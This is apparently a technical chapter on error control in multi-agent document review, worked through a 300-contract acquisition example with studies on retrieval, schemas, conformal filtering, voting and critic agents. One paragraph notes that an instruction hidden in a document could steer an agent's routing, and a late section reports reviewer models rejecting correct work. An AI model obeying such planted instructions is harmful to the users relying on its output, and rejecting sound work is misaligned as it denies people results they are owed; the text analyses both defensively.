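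| Measure | Static | Flexible routing and feedback | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual coverage | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Compliance accuracy | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Revision rate | 3.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Completion time | 134 s | 108 s | 115 s |

The full system's compliance accuracy was 20 percentage points higher than the static system's, a relative increase of 27%. Flexible routing and feedback accounted for 14 of those points, and the parallel attempts added the other six. The more flexible versions were also faster than the static one.

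One question was whether a company had any off-balance-sheet arrangements that could materially affect its finances. The static system found none because the filing did not use the expected keywords. The intermediate version found the disclosure but omitted its financial implications, and the full system reported the amount, $150 million. A contract review that searched only for the words "change of control" would have the same weakness as the static system.

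However, the sample was only five filings. Xia and colleagues do not report how many compliance questions they asked, which language model they used, or how much the results varied between filings. If each filing had ten questions, the difference in accuracy would be ten answers.

The scoring was better than the sample. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the answers with correct responses prepared in advance, not by using the system's own evaluator, which chose between answers during the run. Financial analysts compiled the reference facts for the coverage score. People also rated the outputs for coherence and relevance, but the researchers don't report who these raters were or whether they knew which system had produced each output, so those ratings deserve less weight.

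The comparison is also weaker evidence against fixed workflows than it first appears. Xia and colleagues removed one component of their system at a time and found that shared memory and feedback mattered most. Without them, coverage and coherence fell by more than 20%. But a fixed workflow can include both. The state machine for the contract review already lets the reviewer send work back to the extractor, and its developers could add a shared record of defined terms. The study is good evidence against a one-way sequence in which nobody can correct an earlier agent, but weak evidence for letting agents choose their own procedure.

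Flexible routing also creates a security risk. If an agent reads a paragraph and then decides which agent should handle it, the document influences what the system does next. The risk is modest when the developers have approved every possible destination, because an instruction hidden in the document can then only select among them. It is greater if the agent can invent new tasks or call any tool.

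Developers can also build some freedom into a fixed workflow, as the insurance team did. To find the side letter outside the 300 files, the developers could add a state called *following a reference*, in which an agent could search one additional folder, open up to five documents and return to *extracting* with whatever it found. If it reached the limit without finding the letter, the contract would go to a lawyer with a note of what was missing.

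## Limits on sources and on the form of answers

An extractor that can't send e-mail can still report a clause that isn't in contract 112. To prevent this, developers also limit which documents an agent can search and specify the form of its answer and the evidence it must give for each finding.

### Retrieval from approved documents

Sources are usually limited to a list of approved files. The buyer's lawyers approve the 300 contracts, and the search tool returns passages only from those files. This is a hard constraint on what the agent can look up, but the model could still complete a half-legible clause with standard wording it learned in training.

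Supplying a model with retrieved passages is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Mukans and Barzdins, in *Engineering a Production RAG-Based Agent Platform*, describe how one commercial system does it:

1. Software turns each file into text, using character recognition for scans.
2. It cuts the text into overlapping passages of about 400 to 512 tokens and records the page, section and position of each.
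3. It removes passages that nearly duplicate others.
4. A language model adds a short note on the context of each passage and writes three to five questions that the passage could answer. The software stores embeddings of the passage and the questions.
5. When a query arrives, the software searches by keyword and by meaning, and a model discards irrelevant results.
6. A model writes an answer from the remaining passages and checks each claim against them. If a claim has no support, the system removes it or searches again.

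Retrieval does not eliminate hallucination, as the Stanford tests of legal tools showed. Mukans and Barzdins cite CRAG, a 2024 benchmark on which the best commercial systems answered 63% of questions without hallucinating. Newer models may do better, but their answers can't include a passage that the search doesn't return.

If one search covers all 300 contracts and returns the 20 best passages, each holding one clause, the agent will see at most 20 of the 46 change-of-control clauses, so its recall cannot exceed 43%. Searching each contract separately removes this limit, although section 14.2, with its heading "Assignment", might still rank too low to be returned. Passage size also matters. In an NVIDIA comparison that Mukans and Barzdins cite, whole pages worked best on average, but the best size was different for each of three sets of financial documents.

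A search can also return an outdated clause, because the clause and its replacement cover the same subject and are likely to rank close together. Removing duplicates could make this worse, because an amendment that changes "30 days" to "60 days" is almost identical to the original, and the software might discard either one. A safer design links every amendment to its contract and returns them together.

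Finally, a clause's meaning may depend on text elsewhere. Mondaq gives the example of a licence that appears to assign intellectual property broadly but covers only "Developed IP", which a definition three cross-references away limits to improvements made in the first contract year. A search for assignment clauses may well miss that definition. A program could look up each capitalised term and attach its definition to the passage.

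### Separate document stores

In *SPD-RAG*, Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026) gave every document its own agent and search index. An orchestrator wrote the instructions, each agent searched only its own document, and another model merged the findings. They tested this on 102 questions about financial reports and academic papers. Each question required evidence from every document supplied. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 100.

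| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| One search over all the documents | 33.0 |
| One agent searching all the documents repeatedly | 32.8 |
| One agent and one index per document | 58.1 |
| All the documents in one prompt, with no search | 68.0 |

The separate indexes scored 25 points higher than a shared one, but isolation may not explain the whole gain. Each document's agent could search five times, so an average case of about eleven documents allowed about 55 searches, while the single agent was limited to ten rounds. Putting all the documents in the prompt scored highest, but cost about 2.6 times as much as the separate agents. The 300 contracts are too long to fit in one prompt, but a single 18-page contract would fit, so the extractor could read one whole contract at a time. This would avoid both missed passages and confusion between contracts.

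A system can also divide its stores by subject. *Architectural Hallucination Mitigation in Multi-Agent Document Intelligence*, a preprint, describes MIKA, a platform whose 12 reasoning agents each have a separate store. In a test on clinical text, its error (MAD, probably the mean absolute deviation from reference scores) was 2.16 with a shared store, 1.91 with separate stores holding equivalent content, and 1.58 with the full design. The preprint attributes an improvement of 0.33 to isolation, but according to its labels, 0.33 is the gap between the separate stores and the full design. Separating the stores reduced the error by only 0.25, or about 12%.

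MIKA also uses ordinary code to compare each claim with the source, and rejects claims it cannot match. On 1,240 documents containing 8,431 claims, this reduced the hallucinated share of what users received from 10.0% to 0.29%. If both rates refer to all the claims, the number of hallucinations fell from about 843 to 24. In another test, on 180 documents of four types, MIKA extracted 91.7% of fields correctly, compared with 73.8% for a template-based system, but about one field in twelve was still wrong or missing.

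MIKA's developers ran all these tests themselves, and no outside group appears to have repeated them. They describe the claim check as calibrated on the 1,240 documents. If they tuned it on the same documents they used to score it, the check will probably do worse on new ones.

Isolation can also keep an agent from finding relevant documents. If a side letter is in the correspondence agent's store, the contracts agent can't find it. In *Building a 13-Agent AI System for M&A Due Diligence*, Babin describes a partial remedy in software he wrote for company acquisitions. Fixed rules pass certain findings between specialist agents. When the legal agent finds a change-of-control clause, for example, a rule sends that contract to the finance agent to calculate how much money is at stake.

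### How a schema restricts an answer

Programs handle an agent's answer more easily if it always has the same fields. Developers describe these fields in a schema, which might require a contract number, a page number and a verdict from a fixed list. The answer is often in JSON, a text format that labels each value with the name of its field.

Asking for this format in the prompt is a soft constraint. Software can make it a hard one through constrained decoding. At each point in the answer, the model assigns a probability to every token it might write next. The software works out which tokens could continue a valid answer, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

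p′(token) = p(token) / Z if the schema allows the token, and 0 otherwise

Here Z is the total probability the model originally gave to the allowed tokens.

Suppose the extractor has reached the page field, which must contain a number. The model gives a probability of 0.3 to "14", 0.1 to "41", and 0.6 to various words. The software blocks the words, which leaves a total probability Z of 0.4. Dividing by Z raises the probability of "14" to 0.75 and that of "41" to 0.25. If the clause is on page 14, both the correct answer and a wrong answer in the correct form have become more likely. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls the dangerous outcome "wrong answer, valid schema". Software rejects a malformed record, but it accepts a well-formed record with the wrong page unless something else checks the page.

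### Whether format limits harm reasoning

Language models often reach better answers if they write out their reasoning first, and a schema can leave them no room to do so. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that format restrictions often lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, including school mathematics problems, joining the last letters of several names, and tracking objects that people swap. The order of the fields was one cause. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo put its answer before its reasoning in every response in JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON, so the reasoning came too late to help. On classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better.

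Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* that the free and restricted versions had used different prompts. One restricted prompt told the model to use a tool without naming it or mentioning JSON. When Kurt matched the prompts on Llama-3-8B, the restricted answers were slightly more accurate. Kurt was writing for .txt, which develops software for structured output and so has an interest in this result, but Castillo (2024) reproduced it independently in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* and then tried GPT-4o-mini.

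Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of free answers, followed by that of answers restricted by a schema, in per cent.

| Test | Model | School mathematics | Last letters | Shuffled objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 95, 92 | 83, 86 | 83, 82 |
| Kurt | Llama-3-8B | 77, 78 | 73, 77 | 41, 44 |
| Castillo, no examples in the prompt | GPT-4o-mini | 94, 93 | 87, 87 | 95, 90 |
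| Castillo, three examples | GPT-4o-mini | 94, 93 | 92, 93 | 93, 66 |

Kurt was right that poor prompts had distorted the original comparison. But the 27-point loss in the last row shows that better prompts don't always remove the problem.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) later separated the effect of asking for a format from that of enforcing it in *The Format Tax*. Across six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for enforcing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost no accuracy on average. GPT-5.4 nano also did well when only asked for a format, but enforcing XML lowered its score on competition mathematics by 59 points.

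Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and prove that enforcement can't reduce accuracy under certain conditions. The prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning must stay the same, and the schema must allow the correct answer Y*. Blocking other tokens then gives

P′(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y*)

because no Z is greater than 1. The researchers also tested eleven open-weight models, and enforcement generally matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and format were the same. The proof is sound but narrow. It covers a schema that restricts only the final answer, so it doesn't show that restricting the reasoning is harmless. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error, which favours enforcement.

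*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern from Lee and colleagues. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The study tested only three models, so the size of the larger loss may be due more to Llama-3.1-8B than to enforcement in general. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also found large losses in weaker models. GPT-4o-mini solved only 10% of hard mathematics problems when it had to reply through a function call, because in practice it wrote no reasoning first.

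The studies disagree about the cause, but the remedy is fairly clear. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, do this in a single response. The model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token that switches the schema on. The extractor may lose little accuracy under a schema because it mainly classifies and copies. But deciding whether section 14.2 is a change-of-control clause takes some reasoning, so the schema should leave room for that reasoning before the verdict. The developers can check whether accuracy falls by running the same model on the same contracts with and without schema enforcement.

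### Required quotations

A schema can also require evidence. Suppose the extractor has to submit every clause in this form:

```
{
  "contract": 112,
  "page": 14,
  "start": 1204,
  "end": 1335,
  "quote": "Supplier may terminate this Agreement within 30 days after any Transfer by the Company, including by merger or by operation of law.",
  "effect": "Supplier may terminate after a merger"
}
```

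A program opens the stored text of page 14 of contract 112, takes the 131 characters from position 1204 up to position 1335, and compares them with the quotation. If they match, the program sends the record to the reviewer. Otherwise, it can search the whole contract for the quotation, in case only the position is wrong. It rejects the record if the quotation is not in the contract. No language model takes part in this check, so an invented quotation can't pass just because it is plausible.

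The check would remove the three invented clauses from the earlier list of 47, because their wording does not appear in the cited contracts. Precision would rise from 93.6% to 100%, and recall would stay at 95.7%.

Developers must decide how strict the comparison should be. Babin's program checks the cited page, then the pages on either side, then the whole document for a match of at least 80%, and finally other files. Accepting near matches helps with scans, where a single misread letter would otherwise cause a rejection. But inserting "not" after "may" in the quotation above would leave it more than 98% similar to the original. For lawyers who want exact wording, the program should ignore only differences in spacing and line breaks. It should also send back a record that cites the wrong contract rather than correct the citation, because many contracts share standard wording.

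The program compares the quotation with the stored text, so the reader's misread "80 days" would pass. Babin's software gives a confidence score of 0.65 to text from character recognition and 0.9 to text from a digital file. The lawyers could use a similar score to choose which quotations to compare with the scan.

Even when the stored text is perfect, the extractor may also copy a clause correctly but misread it. If it wrote in the "effect" field that the company may terminate, when the clause gives that right to the supplier, the record would be false but its quotation would still match. A program that only compares characters can't detect this error, though a second model might.

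If a later amendment deletes section 14.2, the old wording is still on page 14, so the program accepts it, and the lawyers prepare to negotiate over a right that the supplier no longer has. The schema could require the extractor to list every amendment it checked, and the program could compare that list with the files linked to contract 112.

A missed clause produces no record to reject, so even an empty list passes the check. A team that tracked only the number of rejected quotations could think its system was improving when the extractor was reporting fewer clauses. *LegalHalluLens*, a method for diagnosing errors in contract extraction, reports inventions and omissions separately for a similar reason. It was tested on the 510 contracts in *CUAD*.

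The extractor may also ignore a definition. Suppose section 1 of contract 112 says that "Transfer" excludes a merger in which the company survives. The buyer's purchase might then give the supplier no right to terminate, even though the quotation from section 14.2 is exact. The program could require a separate quotation of the definition of each capitalised term, which would at least put the definition in front of the reviewer.

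### Room for "not found"

Suppose the schema requires a quotation from each of the 300 contracts in the example, 254 of which contain no change-of-control clause. For those 254, the software blocks every correct answer because it accepts only a quotation, so the extractor must invent a clause or copy an irrelevant one. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues no longer applies, because the schema reduces the probability of the correct answer to zero.

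The developers can avoid this with a status field that accepts "found", "not found" or "unclear", and require a quotation only for "found". Declining to answer in this way is called abstention. Babin says hallucination fell "dramatically" when he told his agents to write NOT_FOUND if they couldn't find a clause, and he considers this the most important of his five defences. He gives no figures and was judging his own software, but the explanation is plausible.

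No quotation can confirm a "not found" answer, so the extractor should report which pages it read. The program can then reject the answer if any pages are missing. Akay and colleagues tell their agents to search at least twice before concluding that information is absent, which is a weaker safeguard than reading the whole document.

Abstaining more often reduces false statements but leaves more work for people. If the extractor marked 20 contracts as "unclear", a lawyer would have about 360 pages to read. If it marked all 300, it would make no false statements about clauses, but the lawyers would have to do the whole review themselves.

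### Conformal filtering

Developers can set a target and calculate the confidence threshold that meets it, rather than choosing a system's level of caution by instinct. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) adapted conformal prediction, a statistical method, for this purpose in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. Their system splits an answer into claims, gives each a confidence score, and deletes those below the threshold.

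People first check a set of n calibration answers. For each answer i, the developers find rᵢ, the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is correct and stays correct at any higher threshold. They arrange these n values from lowest to highest. If they will accept a false claim in a share α of answers, they use the value in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration answers and α = 0.1, this is the 90th value. The method then guarantees

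P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α

If a new answer comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its safe threshold is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th value, in which case the filter removes every false claim from the new answer.

With GPT-4, this method raised the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80% on a test of biographies, from 78% to 93% on factual questions, and from 75% to 95% on mathematics. Most of the original claims were kept. The method works with any model and any confidence score, although with a poor score it has to delete more claims.

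The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration answers and the new answers could be shuffled together without changing the statistics. The buyer's lawyers could satisfy this by calibrating on a random sample of the 300 contracts, but they would have to check a third of the collection by hand for a sample of 99. Reusing the threshold from another deal would take less work but be less safe. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that correctness could fall below the target when the calibration claims came from a different source. The guarantee also assumes that retrieval has found the evidence needed to judge the answer. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that a failed search undermines this assumption in its own related method.

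The guarantee also holds only on average. A 90% rate could mean 98% on clean digital files and 58% on poor scans, if the clean files make up four fifths of the contracts.

An empty answer counts as correct, because it contains no false claims. This makes ambitious targets less useful than they sound. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on questions that require several facts:

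| Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81% | 67% | 77% |
| 90% | 61% | 41% | 85% |
| 95% | 21% | 11% | 89% |

At the 90% target, only 85% of the answers that still contained claims were fully supported. The system met the target because 39% of all answers were empty and counted as supported. A stronger model would probably keep more claims, but any empty answers would still count toward the target.

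A missing entry is worse for the buyer than an invented one, so the program should keep every entry and send those below the threshold to a lawyer with the page attached.

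## Checks by other agents

A program can confirm that the extractor copied section 14.2 exactly, but checking whether the extractor interpreted the clause correctly requires reading it. Many systems give that job to other agents. In the comparison of agent architectures, teams of agents that cross-checked their results made fewer factual errors, but the size of the benefit depends on the kind of check and on whether the agents make the same mistakes.

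### Four kinds of check

| Check | What the checking agents see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with power to reject | The finished entry, and the source page if the developers allow it | An entry that the reviewer recognises as wrong |
| Debate | One another's answers and arguments | A mistake that another agent can refute |
| Voting | The same task and sources, but not one another's answers | A mistake that only a minority makes |
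| Scoring | An answer, with or without its source | An answer that scores below a set threshold |

A reviewer agent can block an entry only if the surrounding program enforces its decision. In the contract review, the state machine keeps each entry out of the report until the reviewer accepts it. The reviewer sees the extractor's entry but not the reasoning behind it, which may help because a fluent argument could persuade the reviewer to accept a wrong entry.

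In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. An agent can point out something the others missed, such as the definition of "Transfer" in section 1, but it can also talk them out of a correct answer. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) leaves general debate out of its mathematical model because the agents' messages are persuasive and sometimes confidently wrong. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, cite a more favourable result, in which three models criticised one another's answers until they agreed and their score on a test of PhD-level reasoning rose from 46.9% to 68.2%. Some of that gain may have come from consulting three models rather than from the discussion.

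In voting, each agent does the same task independently, and a program counts the answers. Counting is easy when the answer is a date or a yes or no, but harder when it is a summary, because the program has to group summaries that mean the same thing but are worded differently. Developers who use both voting and debate should record the votes first, because the agents' answers are no longer independent once they have read one another's.

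A scoring model gives each answer a number. The program can then block answers with low scores or choose the best of several attempts, as the evaluator did in Xia and colleagues' analysis of annual reports. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean the answer has a 90% chance of being correct unless the developers have compared the scores with answers that people have checked.

### What a majority vote gains

Suppose three agents separately decide whether a section is a change-of-control clause, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err, which can happen in three ways, or when all three do:

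P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

The vote cuts the error rate from 5% to about 0.7%.

Now suppose that 2 of those 5 percentage points are mistakes that all three agents share. On that 2% of sections, the vote is unanimous and wrong. On the other 98%, each agent errs independently with probability q = 0.03/0.98, or about 3.1%, which keeps its total error rate at 5%. The majority's error rate is then

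P = 0.02 + 0.98 × (3q² (1 − q) + q³) = 0.0227

or about 2.3%, three times the rate with independent errors. Adding voters hardly helps:

| Voters | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, 2 points shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 2.27% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 2.03% |
| 13 | 0.0001% | 2.00% |

Majority voting may also be wrong for the buyer, who worries more about omissions than false entries. The program could instead keep any section that at least one of the three agents selects. If the agents' errors were independent, it would miss a real clause only 0.01% of the time, when all three overlook it. But if each agent wrongly selects 5% of the irrelevant sections, the list would include about 14% of them, and the lawyers would have to remove those. Mistakes the agents share would remain under this rule too.

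### Why agents make the same mistake

Running one model several times is the easiest way to get several votes, but often the least useful. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested how well models judge whether computer hardware designs meet their specifications. It sampled five answers from each of three commercial models, with some randomness, and used the majority answer. All five votes were identical for 93–94% of the designs, and majority voting either left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 1.3 percentage points.

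Models from different companies can share errors too, because they learn from much of the same public text. If a section headed "Assignment" is about transferring the contract in most of that text, several models may overlook the words "by merger" in section 14.2.

Other shared errors come from the input. If the reader agent misreads "30 days" as "80 days", every voter that works from its text will report 80, whichever company made the model. A search that fails to return an amendment likewise affects every voter that relies on it. Giving some voters the original scan, or a separate search, would help more than adding another model.

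Agents can also vote unanimously when their instructions are ambiguous. If the lawyers haven't said whether to include expired contracts, three agents may all leave them out, and the vote won't show that the instructions could be read either way.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Stanford's HELM (71 models) and one run by Hugging Face (349 models). When two models were both wrong on HELM, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

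Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM after allowing for other features. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Using more accurate models therefore improves each vote but may reduce the benefit of combining several votes.

These percentages can't go straight into the voting formula, because they describe only the cases in which both models are wrong, and the formula also depends on how often that happens. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always agree. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) addresses both points. Among cases in which at least one of two models is wrong, it measures how often both give the same wrong answer. For four example pairs on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions,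 this share ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. Two voters from the example above, with 2 points of shared error, would score about 0.26. The measure rises when models are wrong more often, so a figure from hard science questions may not hold for contracts.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) studied 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions and found 160 questions that every model answered wrongly. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer from nine. No vote among these models could have produced a correct answer to any of the 160. The models are now old, and newer ones may fail on fewer questions.

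Shared errors also distort scores. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, so a law firm that used last year's model to score a better extractor could conclude that the new one was worse.

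### The Six Sigma Agent

Patel and colleagues, at the software company Lyzr, built a system around voting. A planner divides a job into small actions. Five agents, which can run on models from different companies, each perform every action independently, and software groups the answers that are similar in meaning. If the largest group has at least 60% of the votes, a model picks the best answer from it. Otherwise the software adds more agents, at most four at a time and 13 in total.

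The grouping uses embeddings, which can miss the difference that a single "not" makes. Opposite answers about whether the supplier may terminate could therefore count as votes for the same answer.

The paper describes three uses: processing financial documents, routing customer support requests and analysing contracts. It gives these error rates:

| System | Errors per million actions |
|---|---|
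| One GPT-4o-mini agent | 50,000 |
| One GPT-4o agent | 10,000 |
| Five samples of the whole job, without dividing it | 5,000 |
| Six Sigma Agent, five voters | 1,100 |
| Six Sigma Agent, up to 13 voters | 3.4 |

The main result is the drop from 50,000 to 3.4 errors per million, which the paper calls a 14,700-fold improvement in reliability. The last two figures are calculated, though they look like measurements. According to an appendix, they "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which is the independent-error calculation above with more voters. The paper doesn't give the number of tasks or name anyone who checked the answers. A test would need about 880,000 actions, even if the system made no mistakes, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate was no higher than 3.4 per million.

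With 13 voters who each err 5% of the time, the formula gives about 1.0 error per million, not 3.4, which is the target from the Six Sigma method of quality control in manufacturing. The formula also assumes that all 13 agents vote every time, but the published procedure accepts an answer with three of the first five votes. Elsewhere, the paper describes a 3–2 split as a reason to add voters. If the system follows the procedure as written, its error rate on yes-or-no questions would stay near the five-voter figure.

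Correlated errors matter more. Patel and colleagues write ρ for the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the agents always fail together, and they derive

P ≤ (1 − ρ) × P(independent) + ρ × p

The paper reports a ρ of 0.42 for a single model, 0.18 for the same model with more randomness in its answers, and about 0.08 across different model families. In the earlier example, where 2 of the 5 points are shared, ρ is 0.39. With ρ = 0.08 and p = 0.05, the formula allows about 4,000 errors per million. That would still be a useful twelvefold improvement on one GPT-4o-mini agent, but it is over a thousand times the headline rate. The paper claims that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but solving the formula for the target of 3.4 errors per million gives a limit of about 0.00005 with 13 voters.

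The agents' disagreements may be the system's most useful output for contract review. About 14% of the actions in contract analysis needed extra votes, compared with 8% in financial processing. In one example, the agents split 2–2–1 over a 47-page software licence and, after extra votes, favoured an exception that removed the cap on liability for gross negligence by 9–4. A split vote is a good reason to send a clause to a lawyer, but a unanimous vote is a weaker reason to skip legal review, because the agents may all have made the same mistake.

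### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) measured a very low error rate in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1).

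MAKER gives each move to a separate agent, which sees only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. More agents attempt the same move until one answer leads every other by k votes. If each vote is correct with probability p and there is one rival answer, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If one vote in a thousand is wrong, a single agent per move would almost certainly fail somewhere in the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The researchers used a lead of three with GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model, and the system completed every move correctly. The correct move at each step is known, so they could measure the result without anyone having to judge the answers, though they measured only one run of one puzzle.

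The software also discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than about 750 tokens, because such responses were more often wrong. This is a reason not to always enforce a schema, since forcing a wrong response into the correct format would hide a sign of error. Errors still weren't fully independent. On some moves, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspect responses reduced these shared errors.

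Contract reading might be split this finely if a program asked a yes-or-no question about each of the roughly 5,500 pages in the buyer's 300 contracts and collected votes on each page until one answer led by three. That would take at least 16,500 calls, compared with 901 in the fixed workflow. If each vote were 99% accurate and errors were independent, the chance of any wrong answer in the whole review would be less than 1%. A single vote per page would produce about 55 wrong answers.

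In the puzzle, the position of the disks contains everything an agent needs, but a page of a contract often can't be judged by itself. Section 14.2, for example, may depend on a definition in section 1, and perhaps on an amendment or a side letter. If the agents don't receive the definition, they may all make the same mistake. Someone also has to decide which other passages belong with each page, which takes the kind of reading that splitting the document was meant to avoid. Meyerson and colleagues gave the agents the strategy for the puzzle, and they leave open which tasks can be split this way.

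The method also needs the correct answer to be the most likely one at every step. If each vote has only a 40% chance of correctly identifying section 14.2 as a change-of-control clause, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of the right result from 40% to 23%. The method is better suited to small mechanical tasks, such as copying a date or checking whether two versions of a sentence match, although ordinary code can do some of those.

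### The Team of Rivals

Isotopes AI, a company that sells data analysis, relies on reviewers instead of votes. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes its system of more than 50 agents. A planner writes a plan and states in advance what an acceptable result must contain. After the user approves the plan, other agents write code to carry it out. The code runs separately, so the agents see summaries instead of the raw data. Critics, which use models from a different company than the writing agents do, check the code, the charts and the final output. Any critic can reject the work and send it back, even if the others approve.

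In one task, the system matched nine invoices to a company's recorded expenses. The code critic flagged that the first attempts had left out invoice numbers, dates and totals. Without this check, the system would have produced tables with blank fields and no warning. The healthcare invoices took four attempts.

The company counted what happened in 522 sessions with real customers, all in financial analysis:

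| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Passed every critic at the first attempt | 130 |
| Passed after the code or chart critic sent work back | 344 |
| Passed after the final critic sent work back | 7 |
| Rejected by the user | 41 |

The headline success rate of 92.1% measures the share of sessions in which the user didn't reject the result. No expert compared the results with correct answers, so a session in which the user overlooked a wrong figure would have counted as a success. The paper also gives a probability formula that "matches" the observed 7.9% rejection rate, but the formula multiplies ratios taken from the same table (392/522 × 48/392 × 41/48 = 41/522). The match is therefore guaranteed and isn't evidence that the critics fail independently.

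A small experiment on one invoice task, with a known discrepancy of $40, gives better evidence of accuracy. A single agent found the correct discrepancy in six of ten runs, and the full system found it in 18 of 20. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). The full system also used several models and took 4.2 minutes instead of one or two, so the critics may not account for all of the difference.

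The researchers also took five runs in which the single agent had been right and asked it to verify its work. It changed three of the answers to wrong ones. Five runs are too few to establish a rate, but they show that asking an agent to check its own work can introduce errors.

Using critics is expensive. In the 392 sessions that needed at least one retry, retries accounted for 38.6% of what customers paid and 21.8% of the processing time. That money and time were well spent if the critics were stopping real errors. The researchers assume they were, but acknowledge that they couldn't measure how often a critic rejected correct work.

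### Reviewers that invent faults

A model told to look for faults may report some that don't exist. Guttenbeil (2026), an Australian lawyer, complains in *Hallucinated scepticism* that when he asks AI tools to attack his strongest documents, they almost always invent weak points instead of finding real ones. This is one lawyer's experience, but experiments on computer code suggest the same problem.

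Mahmud gave 12 models 114 correct hardware designs and 114 faulty ones, one at a time. Between them, the models rejected correct designs 325 times and accepted faulty ones only 59 times. The table shows six of the models.

| Reviewer | Faulty designs accepted | Correct designs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% |
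| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

The best single model reached 97.4% accuracy, so the problem isn't inevitable. A majority vote of three models from different companies reached the same accuracy. Some of the wrong rejections misapplied a rule of the programming language, and others relied on requirements that weren't in the specification. A contract reviewer could make a similar mistake by rejecting section 14.2 because it never uses the words "change of control".

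In the contract review, a clause that is wrongly rejected can end up omitted. Suppose the reviewer has the same error rates as Gemini 3.8 Flash and checks the earlier list of 47 entries. It would reject all three invented clauses, but also about six of the 44 real ones. If the program deleted every rejected entry, recall would fall from 96% to 83%. The state machine avoids this by returning rejected entries to the extractor and, after a third rejection, sending them to a lawyer. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues expect retries to correct wrong rejections eventually. But the identical votes in Mahmud's study suggest that a reviewer will often repeat its mistake, and an extractor that keeps getting the same objection may drop the clause.

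The order in which a reviewer gives its verdict and its reason affects its accuracy. In Mahmud's standard format, the verdict came first and the reason second. In 15 responses, a model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. For three of the models, he tested the order separately from an instruction to work through the design step by step. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. Adding the instruction but keeping the verdict first lowered accuracy by about one point.

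Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that models rejected more correct Python programs when they had to explain their verdict and propose a fix. That prompt also asked for the verdict first and required an explanation only if the model rejected the program, which may help to explain the result. A reviewer's schema should therefore ask for evidence before the verdict, whether the reviewer accepts or rejects.

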